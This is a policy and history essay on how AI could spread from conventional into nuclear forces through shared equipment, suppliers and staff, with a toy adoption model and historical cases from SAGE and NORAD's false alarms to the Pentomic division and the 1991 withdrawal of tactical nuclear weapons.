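The association does not estimate the drawbacks. A human transfer that took one minute would use a tenth of the ten minutes a president has to deliberate. Rejecting AI-processed data would have greater drawbacks, because officers would lose some of what the shared sensors detect and have to compare more of the remaining feeds by hand.

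### Aircraft and missiles that carry either warhead

Analysts call conventional and nuclear forces entangled when they share equipment, bases or networks, so that what happens to one affects the other. For example, if the Air Force fits the B-52 bomber with AI-driven sensors for conventional missions, the plane will carry the same sensors on a nuclear mission unless someone removes them. The sensors could stay for a long time, since the B-52H has been in service for 64 years, as General Davis, who leads Air Force Global Strike Command, told the Senate. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so any AI guidance engineers added for hitting ships would also be there when the warhead was nuclear.

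The Air Force could close this channel when it certifies an aircraft for nuclear missions, by requiring crews to remove the sensors or load a simpler version of the software. It would then have to test two versions and train crews on both, and switching between them would take time in a crisis. If it kept a single version, every conventional update would have to wait for nuclear approval. China could reserve some DF-26s for nuclear warheads, but it would lose the flexibility that makes such a missile attractive. This channel does not affect missiles with only a nuclear role, such as the Trident II and Minuteman III.

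Entanglement can be dangerous even if no nuclear system uses AI. In an example from the Arms Control Association, conventional planning software trained on faulty data proposes strikes on an enemy's nuclear command facilities, even though no one intended to threaten them.

### Common suppliers and software

Suppliers can bring AI into nuclear forces by offering a product that already exists. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles* reported that the Air Force was looking for a single AI interface to Minuteman III maintenance data, which it keeps in about 60 disconnected systems. The tool would have no part in launching missiles. The New Republic argues, from contracting records and commanders' statements, that the AI used in the strikes on Iran is now coming to the nuclear arsenal. Its evidence mainly concerns strategic intelligence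 and forecasting, so it supports a narrower claim.

Experts disagree about whether to encourage this. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. They concluded that modernisation should emphasise innovation instead of replacing Cold War systems like for like, and that Congress should find new ways to work with commercial firms. They argue that commercial technology is already changing the world around nuclear forces and exposing them to new threats. The Arms Control Association, by contrast, wants the new NC3 systems to do what the old ones do, with better reliability and cybersecurity but no unnecessary software functions, because complex systems can fail in ways that nobody predicts. Which approach is better depends largely on whether old designs become unsafe before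 people have good reason to trust new ones.

Officials could keep a supplier's AI out of nuclear systems by writing a contract that guarantees them a version without machine-learned components and the right to keep it when the supplier updates its main product. This is expensive because other customers wouldn't share the cost. If a supplier spends $50 million a year maintaining a program, fifty military customers who share it would pay $1 million each, but a nuclear command that needed its own version might have to pay most of a second $50 million alone. Disclosing the use of AI would be much cheaper. Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments that support nuclear planning.

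Buyers can also change suppliers. The Pentagon showed that it was willing to give up a particular model when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. But replacing one company's AI with another's does not make staff less dependent on AI.

### Staff who can no longer do the work by hand

An officer who has always used AI to compare intelligence reports will not know how to do it manually when she joins a nuclear staff. Her new commander must either teach her the older method or buy the tool she knows. Experienced officers can also lose skills. Shaw and colleagues warn that overusing AI may leave people "deskilled", or no longer familiar with essential tasks. No published study seems to have measured this among nuclear staff, so any estimate of the effect's size is a guess.

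A planning staff could lose the ability to work manually quickly, because military postings are short. If officers serve three years and the staff stops teaching the manual method, then three years later almost nobody there will have learned it on the job. The written instructions may survive, but people who have never followed them under pressure will be slow and make mistakes.

Commanders could prevent this by teaching the manual method first and holding regular exercises with the AI switched off. An extra three months of training would take up about 8% of a three-year posting, and working without AI one day in ten would give up roughly a tenth of its benefit. This is probably the least demanding option, but it is easy to abandon because nobody sees the loss of manual skill until the software fails. Commanders would also have to avoid punishing poor results, or they might get misleading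 test scores like those the Air Force discovered at Malmstrom.

### When would a nuclear force switch?

A simple model can combine these channels. Let *x* be the share of a country's conventional forces that depends on AI, from 0 to 1. A nuclear force can join the shared AI system, which is worth

*a* + *bx* − *c*,

or keep a separate system, which is worth *d*. Here *a* is the shared system's value before conventional forces depend on it, and *b* is how much value it gains as they come to do so, through set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations. The penalty for failing nuclear surety is *c*. The first two terms have the same form as the payoffs in Arthur's model, which rise in a straight line with the number of earlier adopters. The nuclear force switches when *a* + *bx* − *c* is greater than *d*, or in other words when

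*x* > (*d* + *c* − *a*) / *b*.

The values *a* = 2, *b* = 10 and *d* = 6 are invented and their units are arbitrary, but they illustrate how much depends on the penalty.

| Penalty *c* | Threshold for *x* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | Adoption once more than 40% of conventional forces depend on AI |
| 3 | 0.7 | Adoption once more than 70% do |
| 6 | 1.0 | No adoption, since *x* cannot exceed 1 |
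| 8 | 1.2 | No adoption, with some room to spare |

Whether the spread of AI in conventional forces leads nuclear forces to adopt it depends on the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 3, nuclear forces eventually adopt AI if conventional forces keep adding it, but with a penalty of 8 they never do, even if every conventional unit depends on AI.

The penalty may change. Suppose it starts at 8 and falls by 0.2 a year as officials grant exceptions, while *x* starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.03 a year. The threshold then falls from 1.2 by 0.02 a year, and *x* reaches it after 18 years, at 0.84. This could happen without any official deciding to put AI into nuclear forces. If the penalty stayed at 8, adoption would not happen.

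A decline in the separate system has a similar effect. If its last supplier closes and its staff forget how to use it, *d* might fall from 6 to 3. The threshold would then drop from 1.2 to 0.9, even with the same surety rules. Anyone who wants to keep AI out therefore has to fund the separate system as well as enforce the rules.

The model can also produce lock-in, where path dependence leaves a nuclear force with a system it would reject if it were choosing afresh. If an accident soon after adoption, when *x* is 0.84, persuades officials to restore the full penalty of 8, the shared system is worth only 2.4. The separate system would be worth 6, but if rebuilding it reduces that value by 4, going back is worth only 2, so the force keeps the AI. The same accident a year before adoption would have prevented it.

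In the United States, several bodies influence the penalty *c*. Hays notes that the head of Strategic Command has led the whole NC3 enterprise since 2018. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that General Cotton, who then held the post, said NC3 updates should include AI and machine learning. One of the people best placed to keep the penalty high therefore wanted some of the AI it would hold back, although he would also have had to answer for any failure. Congress created an oversight council for leadership command systems in its defence act for 2014. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members of Congress have worried that the Pentagon does not give NC3 modernisation enough priority, and a push for faster modernisation could weaken the penalty.

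Officials also have to apply it many times. Shanahan writes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. Far more conventional systems feed into these, or could. A conventional intelligence program may never face a nuclear surety test, in which case *c* is effectively zero. This may be why Shanahan was so sure that AI would arrive through neighbouring systems.

### Which uses the channels reach

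All four channels apply to support work. Mistakes there do little harm because people have time to find them, and AI is useful enough that nuclear forces would probably adopt it without pressure from conventional forces. Path dependence mostly affects which products they buy.

The channels matter most in planning and advice. Nuclear planners work with conventional commands on combined plans, and many of them come from conventional posts, so a separate planning system would slow them down in every exercise. The safeguards are also weaker in this work than for launch equipment, because a staff officer can use AI to draft an option without changing any certified system.

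In early warning, the channels clearly bring AI into the processing of data, but not necessarily into the judgement that an attack is under way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* states that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, and that AI may spread to decision-support tools as confidence grows. Shared networks will bring more AI to the edge of the warning centre. Whether learned software also assesses the attack depends mainly on the penalty, which officials could keep high for that step without separating every sensor from the shared networks.

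Among delivery vehicles, these channels affect bombers and missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. They barely affect missiles with only a nuclear role, except through maintenance and shared suppliers.

None of the channels applies to launch authority. No conventional system does the same job, so an automated launch system would gain almost nothing from being compatible with AI elsewhere. In the model, *b* would be close to zero, so the amount of AI in conventional forces would hardly matter. Shanahan considers automating launch "relatively easy to proscribe", partly because its risks are well understood. A government would need a separate reason to automate it, such as fear that a first strike would kill everyone able to order retaliation.

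## Earlier technologies that spread into nuclear forces

AI could spread from conventional forces into nuclear ones through shared equipment, suppliers and staff. Earlier technologies may have spread the same way, and the cases below cover where each one came from, who opposed it and what overcame the opposition. Nuclear forces adopted nearly all of these technologies, so the cases can't show that adoption was inevitable.

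### Computers in air defence and missile warning

When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American radar operators were still telephoning their sightings to control centres, where staff plotted the aircraft by hand. Scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed sending the radar data over telephone lines to a digital computer. They already had one, Whirlwind, which had begun as a flight simulator for the Navy. Their project became the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), which opened its first centre in 1958. Its computers combined data from many radars, tracked each aircraft and calculated where fighters should fly to intercept bombers.

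In *The Closed World* (1996), the historian Paul Edwards describes how automated command conflicted with a military tradition of giving authority to experienced leaders. The generals of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, also thought the money would be better spent on offence. Fear of a Soviet atomic attack overcame both objections, with help from scientists who had influence with senior officials.

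SAGE, an air defense system, could steer some interceptors through their autopilots, and some of these aircraft carried nuclear rockets for destroying bombers over North America. An officer still had to assign each weapon to a target, and SAGE had no part in ordering a strike on the Soviet Union.

By the time the Air Force finished the SAGE network in the early 1960s, missiles had become the greater danger, and SAGE could not track them. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of giant radars in Greenland, Alaska and England, gave about 15 minutes' warning. Nobody could plot a missile's path by hand in that time, so there was little room to argue about using computers. But in October 1960, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the Greenland radar picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, which staff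 quickly recognised as false.

Edwards doubts that SAGE would have worked well in a real war, but he credits it with making computers a normal part of command in the Air Force. SAC soon ordered a computerised control system too. Professional norms seem to have changed, more because officers had grown used to computers than because computers had been proven to work. But American air defence in 1958 existed mainly to stop atomic bombers, so the norm spread from one part of the nuclear mission to another, rather than from conventional forces to nuclear ones.

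### The ballistic missile

Ballistic missiles first carried conventional explosives, in the German V-2s of 1944. The US Air Force began studying an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) after the war, cancelled the work in 1947 and revived it in 1951 at low priority. Its leaders had made their careers in bombers, and Edmund Beard argues in *Developing the ICBM* (1976) that their attachment to the bomber delayed the missile by years.

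Air Force officers who disliked long-range missiles had a reasonable technical objection. The early plans required a warhead to land within about 1,500 feet of its target after flying more than 5,000 miles, and no guidance system of the time could do that. Once scientists expected to build a hydrogen bomb light enough for a missile, a miss of two or three miles became tolerable. A committee under the mathematician John von Neumann recommended a crash programme in February 1954. Trevor Gardner, a civilian official, pushed for it, and the Air Force gave the job to a new organisation in California under General Bernard Schriever, at some distance from the bomber generals. The Army was developing long-range missiles too, so even Air Force officers who disliked the weapon had a reason to keep another service from controlling it.

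A RAND study from the 1950s estimated that the Soviet Union would have ICBMs by 1960–61 and warned that these missiles or Soviet bombers could destroy the Strategic Air Command's planned force. Hays describes how the 1957 launch of Sputnik and fears of a "missile gap" led to large investments in warning radars and protected command links. The first American ICBMs went on limited alert in 1959.

Civilians and a few determined officers changed the force before most of its members accepted the change. Those members had not become used to missiles through conventional forces either, because a missile that misses by two miles is useless with ordinary explosives.

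The ballistic missile probably changed the launch decision more than any computer has, even though it didn't automate any part of that decision. Strategic Air Command could send bombers towards the Soviet Union on an uncertain warning and call them back. Missiles could not be recalled, so a president who wanted to act before the enemy's warheads landed could not reverse a launch if the warning proved false, and depended much more on the radars and computers that supplied it.

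### Computerised war planning

In 1960 the defense secretary set up a joint Air Force and Navy staff at Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska to write a single nuclear war plan. The first plan involved more than 3,000 weapons. Each needed a target, a route and an arrival time, and planners had to keep one weapon's explosion from destroying the next bomber. Changing one arrival time could disrupt dozens of others, a kind of problem that computers solve faster than people.

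SAC already had the computers and the experience, which was one argument for putting the joint staff there. The Navy's leaders objected strongly because they did not want Air Force officers choosing targets for their submarines. President Eisenhower settled the dispute by backing the joint staff.

George Kistiakowsky, his science adviser, inspected the work that autumn and concluded that the plan aimed far too many weapons at many of its targets. The excess came largely from rules officers had set for how certain the destruction of each target had to be. A computer could apply these rules without error and still produce an absurd plan. Kistiakowsky could at least dispute the rules because they were written down.

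War-planning computers were one step removed from the launch decision, because they helped build the options from which a president would choose. Nuclear forces adopted them because there were so many weapons to coordinate, and planners would have wanted them even if conventional forces had never used computers.

### An early attempt to plan nuclear strikes with AI

In the 1980s the Soviet Union began putting ICBMs on trucks and trains, which American plans written months ahead could not reliably target. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment (SAPE), a research project of the late 1980s meant to address this problem. It would have used expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists, to translate reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans for B-2 bomber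 crews. Under a hypothetical rule, if a satellite had detected a launcher at a crossroads an hour ago, the plan would cover every road the launcher could have taken since.

SAPE would have proposed targets during a crisis or war, which would have put it very close to the launch decision, though it would not have controlled any weapons.

AI researchers had taken an interest in nuclear war long before this. In a 1967 Stanford dissertation, *An Adaptive Command and Control System Utilizing Heuristic Learning Processes*, Callero set out to automate the allocation of defensive missiles against incoming ones, using a program that learned. By the 1980s there was much more money for military AI, including a large computing programme called Strategic Computing at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous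 Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, won funds for the programme by promising specific military applications, which his colleague Robert Kahn considered something of a fool's errand. Researchers whose funding depends on such promises have an incentive to find military problems for AI to solve.

There is little public sign that SAC resisted SAPE. The project suited SAC's interests, because its commander, General John Chain, was arguing in 1987 that manned bombers were essential for hunting mobile missiles. AI that helped bomber crews find their targets would have provided a new justification for bombers.

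No public evidence shows that SAPE became a working part of the nuclear forces, and no detailed public account of how it ended seems to exist. Geist and Lohn write that the AI of the time struggled with such applications. Much of the demand for SAPE also disappeared. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, SAC closed in 1992, and the government cut the B-2 fleet from a planned 132 aircraft to 21. The goal of adaptive planning survived in another form, and the Department of Defense's *Operational Requirements Documents for USSTRATCOM Strategic War Planning System*, written for SAC's successor, list requirements for "adaptive planning" alongside those for plans prepared in advance.

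The idea was more plausible than its fate suggests. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that American intelligence became much better at tracking submarines and mobile missiles during the Cold War than most scholars believe. Such software might therefore have had useful data to work with.

SAPE is the only one of these cases that involved AI in the modern sense, though its rules were handwritten. It fits the claim of cultural inevitability badly, because research on AI for nuclear planning began when no conventional force depended on AI, and a change in Soviet missiles prompted it. In late 1985 an American general was still complaining that AI had done nothing for the Army.

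### The warning centre's unwanted computers

A 1970 procurement order supports the claim better than the famous inventions do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American services, began to standardise computers across all the major commands, conventional and nuclear. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, the missile-warning command NORAD concluded that the standard machines could not do its work, but the Joint Chiefs and the Air Force overruled it.

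The standard software was not designed to process data as they arrived, so NORAD spent nearly $3 million a year, about a quarter of its software resources, making it do so. NORAD had to postpone 49 requirements for the warning system, and it tracked most of the 4,000 or more objects in orbit with less accurate formulas than planned. The upgrade ran about five years late. The network also served conventional forces poorly. The Press' *U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'* (1981) reported that the auditors had found it failed repeatedly in conventional crises, when traffic was heaviest.

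In this case, general-purpose military computers entered one of the most sensitive parts of the nuclear system without any change in NORAD's professional norms. Its officers protested that the computers were wrong for the job, but had to use them because central authorities wanted a common standard. The auditors had been recommending an exemption since 1978, but the Joint Chiefs still had not granted one by 1981.

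US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described a different way that trouble in one mission could spread to another. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, they reported that defence against bombers had shrunk drastically over ten years. Missile warning, which belonged to the same command, seemed to have lost priority along with it, although the need for warning had grown.

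### Two false attacks at NORAD

Investigating possible attacks was already routine. In their October 1980 report, Senators Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. They counted another 3,703 about harmless events or changes to the sensors, including about twelve a day in the first half of 1980. Officers went on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people, only four times in this period. By then, they had never convened the final kind, which brings in the president.

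The most alarming of the four took place on 9 November 1979, when screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. GAO traced the alarm to simulated attack data that had entered the real displays while NORAD was testing software on the same computers that handled live warnings. Newspapers blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

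Officers dismissed the alarm because the satellites showed no missiles. This took six minutes according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* says NORAD found the error in three.

The alarms of June 1980 had a different cause. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later they showed more. NORAD told SAC by telephone that it had no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller ordered the bomber crews to start their engines as a precaution. SAC's screens cleared, then showed ICBMs. Later the Pentagon's screens showed missiles from submarines.

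NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip was randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

The officers decided within minutes that the data were false. The numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. Most importantly, the sensors showed no attack. SAC and the Pentagon could check this because they received data directly from the satellites and one kind of radar, as well as processed data from NORAD. Software that merged the two feeds could have hidden the disagreement between them.

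Robert Gates, who had served on the White House staff, later wrote that a report of a Soviet attack woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning. Brzezinski was told in a second call that the attack involved 2,200 missiles, and he was a minute from telephoning President Carter when he learned in a third call that the alarm was false. The story is usually dated to November 1979, but later research has questioned this. June 1980 seems to fit better, given the hour and a missile count that contains only twos and zeros.

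NORAD then ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and on 6 June the false attack warning appeared again. SAC's crews started their engines a second time. NORAD had already installed a software check for this error, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown admitted in a memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), that the check had not immediately identified it.

Officials disagreed about the danger. GAO wrote that the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 "nearly caused an international crisis". In the State Department memo *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew compared the computer to a burglar alarm and said it had no direct role in any decision to retaliate. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the country had not come close to nuclear war, but they noticed confusion after the officers had identified the data as false. They asked whether the same staff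 could have recognised a real attack that began with a burst of bad data.

The burglar-alarm comparison also depends on how leaders plan to respond to an alarm. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, argued that older safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans came to include launching missiles while an attack was still under way. On his account, the new plans tied the warning computers more closely to the launch decision, even though the computers themselves had not changed.

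### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty at the command centre south of Moscow. The journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed him, tells the story in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

The satellites were designed to detect hot missile exhaust at the edge of the Earth, against the darkness of space, so that sunlight reflected from the ground would not cause false alarms. That night the sun, the satellite and some high clouds lined up in a way the designers had not allowed for, and the reflected light looked like exhaust. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

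Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he said years later that he had put the odds that it was real at about fifty-fifty. He thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the system because the military had rushed it into service and he knew its weaknesses from working on it as an engineer. Ground radars detected no missiles in the minutes that followed.

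NORAD's staff could tell that both of their attacks were false by checking the sensors. That would not have helped Petrov, because his sensors had failed. He needed confirmation from a different kind of sensor, but radar could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon some minutes later. Until then he had only his judgement, which rested partly on knowledge that most duty officers lacked. An officer who knew the system only from its manual might well have passed the warning on as real, especially since the computer reported high confidence in it.

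### Better machines, with people added

None of these alarms led a government to take computers out of missile warning. GAO reported that NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million so that simulated attacks could no longer reach the live system. After June 1980, NORAD stopped using warning-style messages to check its lines, added software to compare what went into each message with what came out, and installed a screen showing what it was sending. Soviet engineers reportedly dealt with the cloud problem by checking the satellites' readings against those of another satellite in a different orbit.

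The Americans also gave people more to do in handling warnings. NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning, which had previously gone out automatically. SAC's duty officers, who had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, now usually had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feed first. Brzezinski, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Carter about a permanent secure telephone line between the centres, so that staff could override a false computer warning sooner.

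These repairs were sensible, but they dealt with faults that had already occurred. In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan complains that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape and avoided harder questions about the system's design. The larger problems were slow to go away. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) reported to Congress that the system still used incompatible computers. Confidence in automation survived nonetheless, and by the mid-1980s the Air Force was preparing to install unattended radars in the Arctic.

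The early alarms led to repairs because, as Hart and Goldwater wrote, nobody could do missile warning without computers. Once people can no longer work the old way, they respond to an accident by fixing the new system. The early alarms are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if an AI system failed in a trial, while officers could still do the job without it.

### Culture, money and rivals

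Most of these changes followed a Soviet advance. The atomic test of 1949 led to SAGE, the prospect of Soviet ICBMs led to BMEWS and a faster American missile programme, and mobile Soviet launchers led to SAPE. Without a rival, the United States might have built some of these systems eventually, but it is hard to see why it would have paid for them in the 1950s. War-planning computers are a partial exception, because the size of the American arsenal created the need for them, though the rivalry had produced that arsenal.

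Culture played a smaller part in these cases and often worked against adoption. Bomber officers slowed the move to missiles, and many disliked automated command. Culture helped a technology more once it was in place. The SAGE air-defense system, for example, made computers seem normal to officers who had never seen it tested in war. If the pattern holds for AI, officers' habits would matter more for keeping it in nuclear forces than for its initial adoption.

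Several of these technologies also spread from nuclear forces to other uses, the reverse of what the claim requires. SAGE grew out of a Navy flight simulator, but its first major use was defence against nuclear attack, and IBM later drew on that experience to build an airline reservation system. The United States put infrared satellites into orbit in 1970 to watch for nuclear missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, they gave warning of Iraqi missiles with conventional warheads. In the early Cold War, nuclear forces had priority for money and talent, so new technology often reached them first.

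That is no longer true of AI, because commercial firms develop it and conventional forces are ahead of nuclear ones in using it. Horowitz and colleagues thought in 2019 that risk-averse government bureaucracies were unlikely to lead in adopting machine learning, particularly for nuclear operations. The history of SAGE and the ICBM may therefore be a poor guide to how AI will spread. NORAD's standard computers are a closer parallel, because a central authority chose one system for everyone and the nuclear specialists failed to get an exemption. The specialists objected because they knew what the standard machines could not do, but officers who had used the same AI tools throughout their careers might not think to object.

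## Technologies that nuclear forces refused, delayed or gave up

NORAD's specialists could not keep unsuitable computers out of the warning centre, but other people have kept a technology out of nuclear forces or removed one that had already spread. Their cases test the fourth premise, that no barrier to AI will last. In the best-documented case, the US government tried in the 1950s to spread nuclear weapons through its conventional forces, whereas AI would spread from conventional forces to nuclear ones. Several of the people in charge thought nuclear weapons would inevitably be accepted.

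### "Just another weapon"

*Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) collects forecasts by US officials in the 1950s that nuclear weapons would gain acceptance. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, accepted the "ultimate inevitability" that smaller "tactical" weapons meant for battlefields would gain conventional status. Lieutenant General James Gavin wrote in 1958 that they would become conventional because of their cost, effectiveness and ease of handling.

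Government policy was similar. A National Security Council paper of October 1953 directed that in war the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". A year later NATO authorised its commanders to plan on using them promptly, even against a purely conventional attack.

The Army had its own reason to go along, because having nuclear weapons offered it a way to stop losing money and men. *The Pentomic Era* (Bacevich, 1986) attributes those losses to President Eisenhower's belief that nuclear weapons could deter the Soviet Union more cheaply than soldiers could. General Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff, called the period its "Babylonian Captivity".

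The US Army reorganised its divisions to fight with nuclear weapons. The 101st Airborne Division converted in 1956, and Time's *The Pentomic Division* reported that the Army's 18 other active divisions would follow. The new "Pentomic" division had five battle groups in place of three regiments, each battle group had five companies, and each company had five platoons. General James Gavin wanted units big enough to fight alone but small enough that the division could withstand losing one to a nuclear explosion. A division that lost a battle group would lose a fifth of its infantry, instead of the third it would have lost with a regiment.

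The division had Honest John rockets, which could carry nuclear warheads. In 1961 the Army added a nuclear rocket for battalions, the 150-pound Davy Crockett, which had a range of about a mile and a quarter.

Gavin and Taylor's shared background influenced the design. Both had led paratroopers in the Second World War, and they wanted an army that could travel by air. *The Airborne Influence on Atomic Warfare* even says that "the atomic army might as well have been the airborne army". The idea also spread by imitation. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Australia introduced a similar "pentropic" division in 1960. Farrell's theory that armies copy whatever looks modern would predict this.

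By the late 1950s, nuclear weapons in the Army met many of the conditions that the argument for cultural inevitability sets for AI. Senior officers with similar careers favoured them, official doctrine treated them as normal, and the Army funded them heavily. In the 1957 fiscal year, missiles and nuclear weapons took more than 43% of the Army's research and development effort, compared with 4.5% for new vehicles.

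### Why the Army gave up its atomic divisions

The Army tried to show that its troops could fight on an atomic battlefield. In a 1955 exercise in Nevada, an armoured force waited about 3,000 metres from a 30-kiloton explosion and was advancing eight minutes later. Reporters were impressed, but a classified Army report called the exercise unrealistic. Soldiers had spent days positioning the vehicles, and for half an hour before the blast the crews had sat with engines off and sights taped over. When the leading tanks came within 890 metres of the explosion site, the radiation inside them forced the commander to turn away from his objective. The unit's hundred or more wheeled vehicles, which carried its supplies and wounded, did not take part.

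The divisions also worked badly in ordinary exercises. A commander might have to direct up to 16 subordinate units, more than most could manage. *The Rise and Fall of the Pentomic Army* (Williams, 2022) adds that the radios of the time were not good enough for such scattered forces. The new division cost about 35% more per soldier than the old one and had less conventional firepower. Worst of all, wargames suggested that using even one nuclear weapon on the battlefield would quickly lead to using many.

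Some officers publicly doubted that a nuclear war could be kept limited. In 1959 Colonel Arthur Collins wrote in the magazine *Army* that he could see no rational way to do it. He was answering a colonel who wanted the Army to give up on conventional war against the Soviet Union and "go nuclear". Collins later recalled an exercise in which planners simulated a 500-kiloton explosion somewhere between Stuttgart and Munich. Collins, who had seen Hiroshima, asked how much damage the bomb would do, but the planners dismissed the question.

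Most senior critics of the Pentomic division waited until its architects had retired before speaking out. General Donald Bennett then dismissed it as a device for announcing that the Army "has moved into this nuclear age". This criticism comes from interviews recorded years later, which can make people sound wiser than they were, but the Army's actions are consistent with it. After Eisenhower left office in January 1961, the Army dropped the division with what Bacevich calls "almost unseemly haste", and in 1962 it began returning to divisions with three main parts. Australia gave up its version in 1965.

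The return was easier for the Army partly because most of its soldiers had never stopped training for conventional war. Williams notes that few officers at the level of the battle group or below had learned nuclear tactics at all. NORAD, by contrast, could not go back to plotting missiles by hand.

### Thirty more years of nuclear shells

The weapons outlasted the doctrine, and around 1971 the United States still had more than 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe, including artillery shells. Two colonels had warned in 1960 that the Army's investment in these weapons could "chain our country to a strategy" that no longer made sense. Path dependence would explain why the weapons stayed, since they, their crews and NATO's plans were all in place, but the large Soviet force across the border would also explain it.

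That force was withdrawing by 1991. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (2011) describes how quickly the policy then changed. In August, hardliners in Moscow attempted a coup, and for a time Washington did not know who controlled the Soviet arsenal. President George H. W. Bush's staff prepared a new policy in about three weeks. On 27 September he announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships, whatever the Soviet Union did. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. American nuclear weapons were out of South Korea by the end of the year and off Navy ships by mid-1992. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2018) reports that the US stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994.

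Accounts differ on whether the Army wanted to give up nuclear artillery. General Colin Powell, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, thought it was a waste of money, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Army and Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, had opposed his efforts to get rid of it. Cheney later told The Cipher Brief that Powell's dislike of tactical nuclear weapons was the prevailing view in the Army. Both accounts could be true, because officers may dislike a weapon and still defend the mission and budget that come with it. If so, officers had turned against the weapons long before 1991, but the Army gave them up only when the Soviet Union was collapsing and President George H. W. Bush wanted to act quickly.

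The withdrawal was partial, and not every country took part. The United States kept some nuclear bombs for aircraft in Europe, and nobody verified what the Soviet Union and then Russia destroyed. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a nuclear missile with a range of 60 kilometres, which the Stimson Center's *The US Experience with Tactical Nuclear Weapons* discusses. In 2023 Congress ordered a new nuclear cruise missile for the Navy. But American ground forces have had no nuclear weapons for about 35 years.

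### Taboo or poor weapon?

Tannenwald argues that a taboo kept nuclear weapons from becoming ordinary. She defines the taboo as a shared belief that using them first is wrong, which is more than the fact that nobody has used them since 1945. In her account, the pressure came largely from the public and from countries without nuclear weapons. American and Soviet hydrogen-bomb tests spread radioactive fallout, and scientists found strontium-90, which can cause cancer, in milk products. From 1954 a protest movement spread across North America, Western Europe and Japan, while non-nuclear countries pressed for restrictions at the United Nations.

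American leaders fought the taboo, which is good evidence that they thought it existed. Dulles told the National Security Council in October 1953 that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". He spent several years attacking what he considered a false distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. By 1958 Eisenhower was telling him that as much as two-thirds of the world, and half of American opinion, opposed their policy.

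The rival explanation is that tactical nuclear weapons were not much use. They would have killed friendly troops and civilians, and the enemy could have fired back with its own. Scott Sagan, who has questioned official reassurances about nuclear accidents, also doubts the moral explanation. He calls non-use a "tradition" that rests on prudence and the fear of setting a precedent. Tannenwald replies that leaders spoke of a moral obligation, even when they resented it.

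Her best case against the utility explanation is the neutron bomb, a small weapon that released more radiation and less blast. It was supposed to be more usable on a European battlefield, and its opponents disliked it for that reason, because it would have blurred the line between nuclear and conventional war. After protests in 1977 and 1978, President Carter decided not to build it. If usefulness had been the only consideration, a more usable weapon should have met less resistance.

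The taboo explains the withdrawals of 1991 less well. Tannenwald thinks it had largely prevailed by the early 1960s, yet thousands of tactical weapons stayed in Europe for another thirty years. They were withdrawn when the army they were meant to stop had gone. The taboo also wasn't the main reason the Army gave up the Pentomic division, since the officers who criticised the division mostly complained about radios, supplies and escalation. The taboo seems to have kept leaders from using the weapons, while practical judgements had more influence on whether the Army organised around them and kept them.

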